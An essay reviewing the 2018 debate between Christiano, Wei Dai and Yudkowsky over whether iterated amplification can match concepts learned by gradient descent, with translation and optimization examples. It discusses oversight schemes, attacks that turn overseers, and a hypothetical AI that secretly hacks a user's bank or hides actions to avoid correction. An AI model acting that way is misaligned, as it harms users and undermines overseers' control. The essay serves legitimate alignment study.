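# Can iterated amplification match concepts learned by gradient descent? The 2018 objection and the replies

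## Iterated amplification and the objection to it

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that no person can do or judge unaided. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed it as a way to build systems that are both very capable and safe. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current AI answer those, and the person combines the answers into one that the AI then trains on. Each repetition should make the AI somewhat more capable, while the person still judges what counts as a good answer.

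In 2018 several critics doubted that iterated amplification could match ordinary training. They included Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An ordinary network learns any patterns in its data that improve its results, including patterns that nobody can put into words. A group of people passing messages to one another seems to have no way to supply such patterns. If so, a developer who uses iterated amplification ends up with a weaker system than a rival who skips this safety method.

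### The loop

Christiano started from a trade-off that Ajeya Cotra described in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). An AI rewarded for the eventual results of its actions can discover strategies better than any human's, but the reward only approximates what people want, and the AI may end up maximising the reward instead. Training the AI to imitate a person reduces this risk but also lowers the limit on what it can do. Christiano hoped to train by imitation and still produce an AI more capable than a person.

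H is a human, the overseer whose judgements the AI learns from. A is the model in training. Amplify(H, A) is the slow composite of H and many copies of A. In Cotra's example H works as a personal assistant, hands one copy the job of scheduling a client's meetings and another the client's budget, and combines what comes back. Distill trains a single fast network to give the answers that the composite would give, and that network serves as the helper in the next round:

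A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n)))

H is the same person in every round. Only the helpers improve.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) illustrate the mechanism with a toy problem. They gave a network a list that sends each number to another number, and asked where one lands after following the list for a given number of steps. For example, the list might send 1 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 7, 7 to 5, and 5 back to 1, and the question might be where one lands seven steps after 1. H can look up single steps and knows that seven steps are three steps, then three more, then one.

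In the first round, A(0) has random weights and returns noise, so splitting the seven-step question doesn't help H. H can still answer two-step and three-step questions by looking up each step. For example, three steps from 1 lead to 2. Distillation trains A(1) on many answers like that, over many different lists, until it gives them immediately.

In the second round, H asks one copy of A(1) where three steps from 1 lead, and gets 2. H asks another copy where three steps from 2 lead, and gets 7. A single lookup gives the last step, from 7 to 5, so the answer is 5. Training on such answers produces A(2), which handles up to seven steps in one pass without calling other copies. The third round reaches fifteen steps, and the fifth reaches sixty-three, the longest path in the experiment.

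Christiano and colleagues ran the two stages side by side rather than in separate rounds, and used a short program as H. On five tasks of this kind, their networks learned almost as fast as networks trained on the correct answers. Training on the list-following task called H's program only about 7,000 times, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples on these tasks. This is decent evidence that the loop can be stable when somebody already knows a good way to split the problem. As Christiano and colleagues said, it is no evidence about whether people can split up the problems they care about.

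### What gradient descent does

Both distillation and ordinary training usually fit a network by gradient descent. A network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. The training program feeds it an example, measures how wrong the output is (the loss), and calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. It then changes all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process with more examples. The new weights are w − η∇L(w), where w is the current weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the step size.

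This procedure strengthens any internal pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not a person can put it into words. In what follows, "learned concept" means any such pattern in the weights that improves the network's predictions or actions.

Ordinary training measures a network's error against data or a reward for results, while distillation measures it against what the amplified group answered or approved. The network need not copy the group's way of working, and Christiano and colleagues expected that it often wouldn't. It might learn shortcuts that solve a problem as a whole where the group had broken it into parts. But this signal gives the network no incentive to prefer a better answer that the group would have marked as wrong.

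### HCH, and how much each person sees

Christiano uses an idealised limit called HCH, a recursive acronym for "human consulting HCH", to ask how far amplification could go in principle. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018) explains it with a man named Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on down an endless tree. In a stronger version, the copies can also write to one another directly and share a memory, which lets them carry out any computation.

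Nobody could run HCH, but it is a useful yardstick because the amplified group is very unlikely to answer a question that the whole tree can't. Zhu warns against treating HCH as a description of how the trained model thinks. The closest thing to the tree occurs during amplification, when copies split a task among themselves, but the distilled network doesn't have to work that way.

Much then depends on how much of a task each member of the tree sees. Under high-bandwidth oversight, a member might read a whole document and spend fifteen minutes to a day on it, which lets people use their ordinary skills. It also exposes them to what Christiano, in *Universality and security amplification*, calls an attack, meaning a sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Adding more copies of the same person doesn't help, since the argument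 would work on all of them.

Christiano's remedy was low-bandwidth oversight, in which the group keeps splitting a query until each piece is too simple to hide an attack. Testers could then search for attacks directly. He estimated that one person writing a query every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and that a team of ten with some skill at looking in the right places could cover far more than the two million queries they wrote. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 possible queries contained no attack, but unsafe assuming this of 10^30. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^8 two-word messages.

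Splitting a task this way means that nobody sees the whole of it, which Christiano openly accepted. *Universality and security amplification* describes an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries, and whose answers one could in principle store in a giant lookup table. Christiano granted that some human skills would be lost when tasks are split. The standard example is translation, which Wei Dai raised.

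### Why the scheme has to be competitive

A safe system that costs far more than an unsafe one, or does far less, may make little difference, because somebody else will build the unsafe one. Zhu says the aim is AI assistants "competitive with unaligned AGI alternatives", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system with abilities as broad as a person's. His reason is a race to the bottom, in which countries or companies that fear falling behind drop whatever slows them down.

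In the comments under his *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano set himself the demanding standard of "sublinear overhead". If the unsafe system needs C units of resources, the extra resources the safe one needs should shrink towards zero as a fraction of C as systems grow. An overhead equal to the square root of C would qualify, since it adds 10% when C is 100 and 1% when C is 10,000. An overhead that stayed at one or ten times C would make him pessimistic, but he reserved the word "doom" for overhead that grows faster than C.

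Christiano put it more harshly in his replies to Yudkowsky, writing that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed". Yudkowsky was more lenient and wanted something "more like 20-1 slowdown than 1,000,000-1". The toy experiments used about twice as much computation per question as direct training, which is already the kind of constant overhead Christiano worried about. But the doubling depended on how often the program reused each answer (about ten times), so it is weak evidence about how much computation a large system would need.

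Christiano also aimed to compete only with particular training methods, namely reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and the combination of learning and search behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. For each, he wanted a safe counterpart that worked nearly as well. He did not promise to match every technique that a powerful system might later invent or learn. Wei Dai found this boundary hard to draw, because a strong enough reinforcement learner could teach itself to run almost any other kind of AI.

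### The exchanges of 2018

On 8 March 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, with entries due by 20 April. A good entry would not only list difficulties but also show that the natural repairs fail. The first item on his own list of possible fatal problems was that some important kinds of human thinking might be too large for an AI to learn safely in one piece and also impossible to split up safely. Critics later made a similar objection.

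Wei Dai won $5,000 for the post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (spring 2018) and the discussion around it. A commenter, eric_langlois, won $3,000 for arguing that limiting what each member sees may not protect the group, because the group as a whole can still run any program that an attacker hides in the input. William_S won the remaining $2,000 for clearly explaining a design constraint that would make people less hopeful about the scheme.

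Yudkowsky wrote down his doubts on 16 March, and MIRI published them on 19 May as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real but disputed how hard they would be to overcome. Zhu's FAQ followed on 1 July. By then, Christiano's position had become hard to piece together from scattered posts and comments. He asked for corrections to earlier drafts of the FAQ, then endorsed it as a reasonable account of his position.

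### The objection in four premises

The argument below reconstructs the objection from examples that several critics gave, since none of them wrote it out as a single argument. The numbers are for later reference.

1. Training on large amounts of data finds concepts that raise a system's performance.
2. People neither hold many of these concepts nor can state them.
3. A group of people passing messages can use only what its members can apply or express.
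4. The distilled model learns only what the group can demonstrate or reward.

Conclusion: a system trained by iterated amplification falls behind one trained directly.

The first two premises and the conclusion come most clearly from Wei Dai's comments on the prize post. Wei Dai argued that reinforcement learning will presumably match people some day, even on problems that call for creative insight, by developing its own ways of searching for solutions. For amplification to keep pace, H would have to inspect the corresponding mechanisms in a human mind and use them to break problems down, but people can't inspect their own minds in this way.

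The third premise has two sources. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* Wei Dai compares human skill to connection weights deep inside a large network, which respond only to the kind of input that shaped them. If the input is cut into fragments, the person still has the skill but can't use it. Yudkowsky's version concerns concepts that no member of the group ever had. He could not see how a large group of people of modest ability, each working for a day, could collectively understand advanced mathematics unless they were blindly operating a machine that understood it for them.

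The fourth premise is more a description of the method than a criticism of it. Cotra's outline defines Distill as training an AI on "a task that the overseer already understands how to perform". The overseer here is the whole amplified group, so the premise is less restrictive than it looks, and how restrictive it is depends on the third premise. The argument depends heavily on the word "only" in premises 3 and 4. It also requires that the missing concepts matter, because a system that lacked a few marginal ones could still be competitive.

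Wei Dai thought the damage would extend beyond capability to corrigibility, the main subject of the prize-winning post. Wei Dai describes corrigibility there as being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. People rely on tacit knowledge for this too, when they guess what an ambiguous request means or what its author would object to. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally and often miss the ambiguity.

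The third premise is a bigger problem at low bandwidth than at high bandwidth. With high bandwidth, a member can apply a tacit skill to a whole input, so the problem is limited to concepts that no member holds. With low bandwidth, members can't use their tacit skills either. Wei Dai argued to Christiano that the system might be safe if tasks were broken into small enough pieces, and might perform as well as its rivals if tasks were left whole, but that nothing so far showed it could do both.

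## Translating a sentence: a skill its owner cannot explain

Wei Dai used translation as his example of a skill that people lose when they split a task. Someone who has read many English phrases alongside their French versions can translate phrases they have never seen. The translator can use this skill only by reading a sentence and seeing what French comes to mind. Christiano accepted this description and agreed that such a translator cannot break the task into parts.

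A fluent translator might translate "The fisherman left the bank without a catch" as *Le pêcheur a quitté la rive bredouille*. *Rive* means the bank of a river, while a bank that holds money is a *banque*. *Bredouille* is an ordinary French word for "empty-handed" after fishing or hunting. The word "fisherman" determines both choices, and the translator may not notice making them.

If the sentence is split among three people, the first sees "the fisherman" and writes *le pêcheur*. The second sees "left the bank", assumes the more common meaning of "bank", and writes *a quitté la banque*. The third sees "without a catch", which usually describes an offer with no hidden drawback, and writes *sans piège*. The combined French means that the fisherman left the financial institution without a trap. All three may be excellent translators, but none saw enough of the sentence to use the skill.

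The copies of the overseer can still ask one another questions. In what Christiano called meta-execution, one copy sees a single word and answers questions about it. Other copies refer to the sentence only through labels, such as "the sentence with this list of words", and build a description of its meaning without reading it. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano expected that description to resemble the structures linguists use to represent meaning, "though probably richer". The copy that sees "bank" can report that the word has two senses, and another copy can ask which of the two a fisherman is more likely to leave, so that the translation correctly uses *rive*.

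*Bredouille* is harder to recover. Somebody would have to ask whether French has a special word for a fisherman who has caught nothing, and none of the three pieces suggests that question. A large group could ask such questions about every combination of words and search a dictionary for the answers, which might work but would take far more effort than the translator needs. Christiano had proposed meta-execution mainly as protection against attacks, and he later added that it could not provide that protection on its own.

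### Accepting a worse translator

Christiano first replied that one could split the task anyway and accept a worse translation. He wrote that after enough rounds of splitting, the agent might know no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. This agent is the "impoverished overseer" of low-bandwidth oversight.

Christiano's main concern was whether this overseer was still *universal*, meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily capable rather than getting stuck at some level. He granted that such a group would never have the knowledge to solve certain problems, including some that a single person can solve. But he hoped that the simple answers such an overseer can give would form a "core" for reasoning, a small set of steps that produces sophisticated thought when a group repeats it often enough.

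If people are universal at all, a very large core must exist, because all the questions a person can put into words in a lifetime would form one. He thought finding a small core would require a better understanding of intelligence. If amplification works well, he thought it was about equally likely to use a core that people understand or a messier one learned from humans.

This reply makes sense as a plan for safety, but it means accepting that the safe system translates worse than its rivals. Christiano bet that the group would lose particular skills but keep the general ability to reason, which it could then use to regain those skills. That ability would be far more useful than knowing French, but the translation example gives no reason to think that a group of such limited members would have it.

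Christiano did have some informal evidence from a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate. Two debaters argue about what an image shows, in front of a judge who cannot see it. For example, one debater says that the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and supports this by saying that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater wins quite easily. He took this as fairly strong evidence that an amplified group could classify images by working through the same claims in the opposite order, starting with individual pixels and ending with the label "cat".

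Recognising a cat is about as hard to explain as translating a sentence, so the game is a fair response to Wei Dai. But the debaters could see the whole image, and they knew it was a cat before they looked for reasons. Their argument also ended with pixels that the judge could check. An argument about *bredouille* would end with facts about how French people talk, which nobody can learn from the English sentence.

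### Getting the skill back from data

Christiano's second reply was that the group could get such facts from outside. It wouldn't need to know French if it learned a good policy for using the information around it, including human expertise. For translation, that could mean dictionaries, collections of translated sentences and professional translators. The agent would distil what it gathered into a stored state and consult it when translating. Christiano argued that this state could be as expressive as anything the agent might have learned through training. Outside sources would bring their own risks, since an attack might come through a text or a person, but he hoped to keep those risks separate from the agent's training.

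Wei Dai made two objections to this. They concerned learning to understand users, but they apply equally to learning French. The first was that the group's members now contribute little beyond following literal instructions, so it is unclear what the group offers that a developer couldn't get by applying machine learning directly to the data. The second was that an outside expert is a person too. If the group shows the expert long passages, a hostile one might corrupt them, and if it shows only fragments, the expert can't use the skill either.

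The second objection seems right about experts, but it doesn't apply to a dictionary or a collection of translated sentences. A group that relied on those would need a way to turn many examples into usable knowledge. Christiano and others later proposed storing such knowledge as readable text. A simpler question to answer first is how much of a language a learner can get from written rules.

### What a grammar book can teach

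Researchers in machine translation have tested whether written rules can replace learned skill, though none of the experiments below was about amplification. They studied rare languages, many of which have a dictionary and a grammar book but very little translated text. In each experiment, one model read whole sentences, so the results don't show what is lost when several people divide a sentence among themselves.

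Tanzer and colleagues started this line of work with a benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book. They chose Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web, so that models would not already know it. According to *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compact ways to represent long documents, Tanzer's team supplied a full grammar, a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. The team concluded that a language model could learn to translate Kalamang from the book. If the model did so by following the book's rules, that would be encouraging for an overseer who knows no French and has to look everything up.

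But a grammar book contains translated examples as well as rules. In the 500-page Kalamang grammar, examples make up less than a fifth of the text. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the rules and examples separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. They gave different parts of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models at the time, and had it translate 100 test sentences. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures how closely a translation's characters and words match a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

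| Material given to the model | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations were less useful on their own than a bare list of words. Adding them to the examples made no real difference to translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points more than the examples alone, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues laid the same examples out neatly and noted the meaning of each part of a word. They also found that scores rose with the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, which could explain the remaining gap. Results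 were broadly similar for Nepali and Guarani, two languages that were probably in the model's training data.

They then trained a small translation model by gradient descent on the book's example sentences, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini did with the whole book, but it did worse in the other direction, at 28.6.

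These results favour Wei Dai's view of translation, since most of the improvement came from examples and very little from rules. They are less damaging to Christiano's second reply, because his group could consult examples too. However, Gemini already had a general command of language, learned from huge amounts of text, before it was given those examples. An overseer who can handle only a few words at a time would have nothing comparable.

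Explicit grammar did help with other tasks. Aycock and colleagues took the entries on Kalamang from Grambank, a database of the grammatical features of languages, and used a template to turn them into a long description of features such as word order. With this description and the examples, Gemini was up to 3% more accurate at telling real sentences from scrambled ones than with the examples alone. So the form of the rules matters, and a book written for linguists may be a poor test of how much rules can help.

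Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, found a somewhat larger role for explanations. They made new languages by enciphering French and Latin, which disguised the words but kept the grammar regular. They then tested 14 points of grammar and noted which ones the model could have copied from an example. The model learned from explanations, but less well as the grammar became more complex. The easiest test was the plural of a noun, and a harder one was the French rule that "chosen" must agree with "crosses" in "the crosses that we chose". Training the model on worked demonstrations improved its results considerably, but the gains carried over poorly to more complex rules and unfamiliar kinds of grammar.

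The closest of these experiments to Christiano's proposal is by Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*. They worked with Xibe, which has about 30,000 speakers in northwest China, and Chintang, which has about 5,000 in Nepal. They gave models a plan for translating each sentence from its smallest phrases upwards. For the fisherman sentence, the model would work out "without a catch" first and then join it to "left". At each step the model saw the relevant grammar rule and filled in the meaning of the phrase. For comparison, they also gave the same models the same rules and dictionary entries without the plan.

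With the plan, the average score of the largest model tested, Gemma 4 31B, rose from 43 to 65 out of 100 on Chintang, as graded by another AI model. On Xibe it rose only from 60 to 63, and the smallest model had mixed results. Translating word by word from the dictionary scored about 35 on both languages. So a model can translate much better by applying written rules in small steps, at least when somebody has already worked out the right steps for that sentence.

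The plans in this experiment came from collections of sentences in which annotators had marked how each word relates to the others. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write the plans themselves, the models soon learned the format but often got the content wrong, misjudging how the words fitted together and choosing the wrong senses of ambiguous ones. Qwen3-8B, another of the models, scored 46 on Chintang with a plan supplied, 26 after training to write its own, and 24 with neither.

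That failure closely resembles the one in the fisherman example, where the hard part was seeing how the words relate to one another. But it is weak evidence that this step is hard in general. The models were fairly small and had fewer than 2,000 training sentences per language, and Pei and colleagues suspected that the models had too little knowledge of Xibe and Chintang.

### Which rivals count

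Christiano's third reply was that translation lay outside the problem he was trying to solve. In the comments under *Prize for probable problems*, he said that copying a person's expertise, or handing the job to a person, raises different problems from reinforcement learning, and he doubted that all of those problems had clean answers. He aimed to match particular training methods, and a reinforcement learner doesn't begin with a human translator's skill either.

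Wei Dai thought this made the comparison too easy. A rival could do better with a minor variation on Christiano's design, running iterated amplification but leaving the sentences whole. The resulting system would be less safe but better at French translation. Wei Dai asked whether it was "cheating" to let the safe system use amplification while leaving such rivals out of the comparison. Cotra's summary had also given readers the impression that the method could be safe while matching the best performance.

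Christiano answered that a human translator is one example of a data source that is useful but might be harmful, and that a message from aliens would be another. Anyone who wants to use such a source has to deal with its particular dangers, whether or not they are building an AI. For the translator, that means thinking about human psychology, and for the aliens it might mean agreeing not to use the message. He conceded that Cotra's wording was slightly misleading if humans count as a harmful source. He also granted that an AI that learned from a harmful source would end up misaligned, but he did not think this was an especially important problem. He did not consider himself responsible for a difficulty that a trustworthy human would also face.

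This is a sensible way to divide up research, but a developer competing with others would still lose customers to a better translator, whatever made it better. The reply also covers only skills learned from people. If a reinforcement learner worked out French by itself, the safe system would have to match it. Christiano accepted this, and thought that a group starting from a small core could learn whatever such a learner could. Wei Dai doubted it, and the two went on to argue about creative insight and search.

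### Understanding what a user wants

A system that translates badly might still be worth having. Wei Dai was more worried about corrigibility, and argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that dividing up a task takes three kinds of knowledge: what the request means, how to carry it out, and how to stay corrigible. Christiano's replies about translation dealt only with the second.

Wei Dai described the third kind from introspection. A helpful person starts from general beliefs about people, builds a picture of this particular user, and interprets the request in that light. They then look for an action that balances the request against the user's values and the user's control. Much of the information and judgement involved is as hard to put into words as a translator's knowledge of French. In Wei Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into the user's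 bank without leaving a trace because it doesn't know that the user thinks this is wrong.

Christiano called this a failure of competence, not corrigibility, and thought a capable agent could probably avoid it. The agent would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the user's usual means of finding out. He thought such behaviour was easier to rule out than honest mistakes, because the agent has to actively undermine the user. He hoped that a reasonably competent agent that never did this would be in a "basin of attraction", where the user's corrections gradually improve it.

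Even so, somebody in the group must recognise when a step would undermine the user. William_S, who won part of Christiano's prize, suggested that AI researchers could prepare training for the overseers in advance, so that an overseer with fifteen minutes would not have to spot every ambiguity unaided. Wei Dai replied that the researchers can't explain how they spot ambiguities either. Their training would amount to a hand-written algorithm that the overseers carry out as "human transistors", and a computer could run it without them.

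Christiano saw two advantages in keeping the scheme. Amplification might turn an algorithm that is far too slow into a competitive one, and a person answering small questions is more flexible than hand-written code. But he agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities. He hoped the group would get better at this as it grew, without starting to work against the user.

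By this point, Wei Dai had concluded that the post "seriously misunderstood" what Christiano meant by corrigibility. The post had assumed that a corrigible AI must understand users and notice ambiguities about as well as a person does, but Christiano meant an AI that helps as well as it can, however limited its abilities. Wei Dai put a notice at the top to warn readers. Christiano accepted that his writing had been unclear and said he still had no simple definition. He called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

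With this correction, Wei Dai's argument is again about competitiveness. An AI can be corrigible in Christiano's sense and still understand people too poorly to be very useful. Wei Dai expected such an AI either to refuse everything except literal, mechanical tasks or to make mistakes like the bank hack quite often. Wei Dai also asked whether it could attract users and protect their interests against AIs built without such limits.

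Christiano did not expect the AI to be worse than other systems at understanding people by the time it reached human level. He thought its understanding would depend mostly on the capacity of the trained network and what it was used for, and less on how amplification began. Large language models have since become good at interpreting ambiguous requests, which fits his guess about capacity. But they learned this from whole documents and conversations, so they don't show that a group working with fragments could teach the same skill.

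Wei Dai has not changed position since. Wei Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (November 2025) lists problems that Dai has tried to make easier for others to see, including iterated amplification. In the comments, Dai wrote that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems and attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work".

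## Inventing Hessian-free optimization: can small steps add up to a new concept?

Yudkowsky asked about concepts that nobody in the group has yet, whereas a translator already has the skill that gets lost when a sentence is cut up. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he imagines copies of an agent that is smart but knows only ordinary arithmetic. Each copy runs for at most one day in total, and by the end of that day it can understand algebra. He asked how a system of such copies could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

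Yudkowsky ruled out in advance the answer that the copies might carry out by hand the steps of a program that is itself a general intelligence. He compared a copy doing this to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

As Yudkowsky understood Christiano's plan, the limit was one day because the model has to learn from many examples of people at work, and nobody could collect enough if each took a month. Yudkowsky was less worried about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he thought could do good things. He doubted that people of below-average intelligence who each lived for a day would get as far as inventing fire or the wheel.

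### Why he chose this method

Gradient descent works badly when the loss is much steeper in one direction than in another. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and the loss is 100a² + b². Because the loss is so steep in a, the step size must stay below 0.01. With larger steps, a overshoots the minimum by more each time. At a step size of 0.009, b needs about 250 steps to shrink to a hundredth of its starting value.

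A method that also uses curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes, can avoid this. At a = 1 and b = 1, the slopes are 200 and 2, and the curvatures are also 200 and 2. Dividing each slope by its curvature gives a step of 1 in both directions, which reaches the minimum in one update.

In general, changing one weight also affects the slope with respect to the others, so the curvature is a table of numbers, called the Hessian H, with a row and a column for every weight. The best step d solves Hd = −∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights and ∇L(θ) for the slopes. A network with a million weights, far fewer than modern networks have, has a Hessian with 10^12 entries, which would take up about four terabytes at four bytes each.

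Hessian-free optimization, which James Martens brought to deep learning in 2010, gets around this by never writing the table down. An older technique called the conjugate gradient method can solve the equation if it has some way to multiply H by any chosen list of numbers v. Two gradients are enough to estimate that product:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)) / ε

Here ε is a small number. The formula moves the weights slightly in the direction v, measures how much the slopes change, and divides by the size of the move. The result is a list of a million numbers, and it costs about as much as one extra step of gradient descent. (Martens's full method also replaces H with a related table that behaves better where the loss curves downwards.)

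For example, let L = θ1² + 3θ1θ2, with both weights equal to 1, v = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1. The slopes are 2θ1 + 3θ2 and 3θ1, or (5, 3) at the starting point. Moving θ1 to 1.1 changes them to (5.2, 3.3). The difference is (0.2, 0.3), and dividing by 0.1 gives Hv = (2, 3). The full Hessian has rows (2, 3) and (3, 0), and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives the same answer.

Given the two formulas for the slopes, one of Yudkowsky's pupils could do that calculation by evening, because it takes only substitution, subtraction and division. But the pupil wouldn't know why anyone would want the result. To invent the method, someone has to see that curvature would help, that the obvious way to get it takes far too much computation, and that the equation can be solved without the table itself. Each thought makes sense only to someone who already has the one before it.

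This is why Yudkowsky liked the example, though he admitted it was slightly out of date because nobody used the method any more. Acceleration is an everyday example of a second derivative, but he knew of no similar comparison that would explain Hessian-free optimization to someone without calculus well enough for them to use it in a design. Even if one existed, he thought such a person would be very unlikely to come up with it.

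Christiano replied that the obvious way to settle the matter was to run the experiment. He would not attempt this exact task, since developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought amplification could do things that looked even harder to him. He agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had little time. Yudkowsky took this to mean that the scheme works only if the starting agent already has the potential to become very smart.

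### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

The challenge is about safety as well as capability. Yudkowsky once pressed Christiano to say what a large amplified group would look like in practice. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky named this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps fair.

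The name comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person who speaks only English and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. The replies make sense to Chinese readers, but the person understands none of them. Searle used the story to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky allowed that the room as a whole might understand Chinese, but he was interested in the person inside, who could take part in ordering a meal in Chinese and have no way to ask for a dish they like.

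Yudkowsky thought good intentions would get lost in the same way. A decent person whose job is to divide 0.3 by 0.1 can't tell whether the network in training will design medicines or weapons. Letting that person depart from the rules doesn't help, because they don't know which departures would do any good. So a group in which everyone means well can still do harm, and Yudkowsky wanted to know what further assumption Christiano relied on to rule this out.

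Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. But he thought a system works against people only when something in it has been searching or selecting for results that happen to be harmful. He planned to start with weak agents that do no such searching or selecting, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing any, and repeat.

One commenter found this wilfully blind, since even human employees have aims that differ from their employer's. Christiano answered that he had stated a goal and had never claimed to have reached it. He also listed three ways in which harmful selection could creep into an amplified group:

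- People in the group might deliberately search for better solutions in order to keep up with rivals, and fail to control what the search finds.
- Ideas that are good at spreading from person to person might take over, whether or not they are true or useful.
- Now and then a person might start pursuing a harmful goal, at random or because of an unusual situation.

Another commenter, who signed as Eli, pointed out that companies already do things that no single employee could. Companies don't usually run wildly out of control, and Eli thought this was because executives have a fair idea of the whole, even if they miss the details. An amplified group with a similar hierarchy might behave the same way.

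That is a reasonable point about groups of experienced people. But an executive can follow the engineers' summary only because they share many concepts. The person at the top of Yudkowsky's hierarchy is another pupil who began the morning with arithmetic, and who would understand little of any summary of Hessian-free optimization.

### Human transistors

A commenter took up the challenge with a different task, which was to work out how to copy a human mind into a computer and run it 10,000 times faster than normal. The argument had five steps:

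1. However the group divides the problem, solving it takes the equivalent of at least a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist.
2. This reasoning involves gathering new knowledge and combining it to reach further conclusions.
3. In a group of people who see only fragments, the reasoning would take place in a kind of virtual machine, with the people as its transistors.
4. Nobody knows how to make such a machine safe unless they already know how to make safe AI.
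5. So the group either refuses to do the reasoning because it is unsafe, or does it anyway and risks a catastrophe.

Wei Dai had called overseers "human transistors" when they follow an algorithm that somebody else wrote. In this case, the algorithm emerges from the messages between people without anyone writing it, much as an ant colony finds food by a method that no single ant knows.

Christiano objected to the first step. The group has to divide up the problem, but doesn't have to reproduce one scientist's year of thinking. He asked whether the commenter really believed that 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week and working one after another, could not match one scientist thinking for a year. Together they would have about 1,900 years of thinking time. A problem like this one has several possible approaches, each with its own constraints to check, and each constraint calls for models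 and observations. Different people can work on all of these, though with some waste.

The commenter conceded this, and thought it plausible that large teams with a week each could safely reproduce any human intellectual progress. But the commenter doubted that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could do the same, even though they would have at least 10,000 times as much total thinking time. The commenter guessed that even ten million of them could not replace one scientist with a week, unless they acted like transistors in a computer.

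The difference is the time needed to catch up. A newcomer has to absorb what the others have found before adding anything. If that takes two days, a scientist with a week has five days left for new work, while a scientist with ten minutes never finishes reading. The commenter compared the ten-minute scientists to alchemists whose lives are too short to master what earlier alchemists wrote down. Once no single person can hold all the knowledge, the thinking has to happen between people, which is step 3.

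Both sides accepted that a week is probably enough for a trained scientist, which narrows the disagreement a good deal. The argument is therefore strongest against low-bandwidth oversight. Yudkowsky's pupils fall between these two cases, since they have a whole day, but the newest would need months of lessons before they could read a paper on optimization.

### Spreading a theory over many people

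Christiano answered that nobody has to catch up, because a group can divide the knowledge as well as the work. His example was the theory that reality is the one thing that satisfies both constraint A and constraint B. One person can be responsible for A and another for B, and a third can refer to "the theory" and question them both without knowing what either constraint is.

In Yudkowsky's case, one part of the group would keep track of what it has learned about curvature, and another would handle the conjugate gradient method. If a member asked whether the solver still works when a curvature is negative, the first part could explain when negative curvatures occur, and the second could explain what the solver does with them. In principle, each part could itself be a large group, with the work divided until every piece is small enough for somebody who knows only algebra.

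Yudkowsky had earlier offered calculus as an example of understanding that a group could not divide up like this. Christiano replied that many people can quite easily divide up anything that people can formalise. He saw intuition in such cases as a shortcut to conclusions that would take a long time to reach by formal steps, which he thought was "exactly the case where amplification works well". The group would work through the long derivation, and distillation would supply the shortcut.

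He dealt with creative insight separately. In place of a person's flash of inspiration, the group could generate a huge number of candidate solutions, perhaps by sampling the kinds of ideas that people have, and check each one. Checking then becomes the hard part, since a powerful search may also find a candidate that fools the checkers. A formal theory that nobody understands raises a similar worry, because it may do something harmful besides making predictions.

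As with translation, Christiano set aside skills that exist only in one person's brain. He cared about whether the group was universal, and Yudkowsky's pupils test this cleanly because they have no hidden mathematical training to lose.

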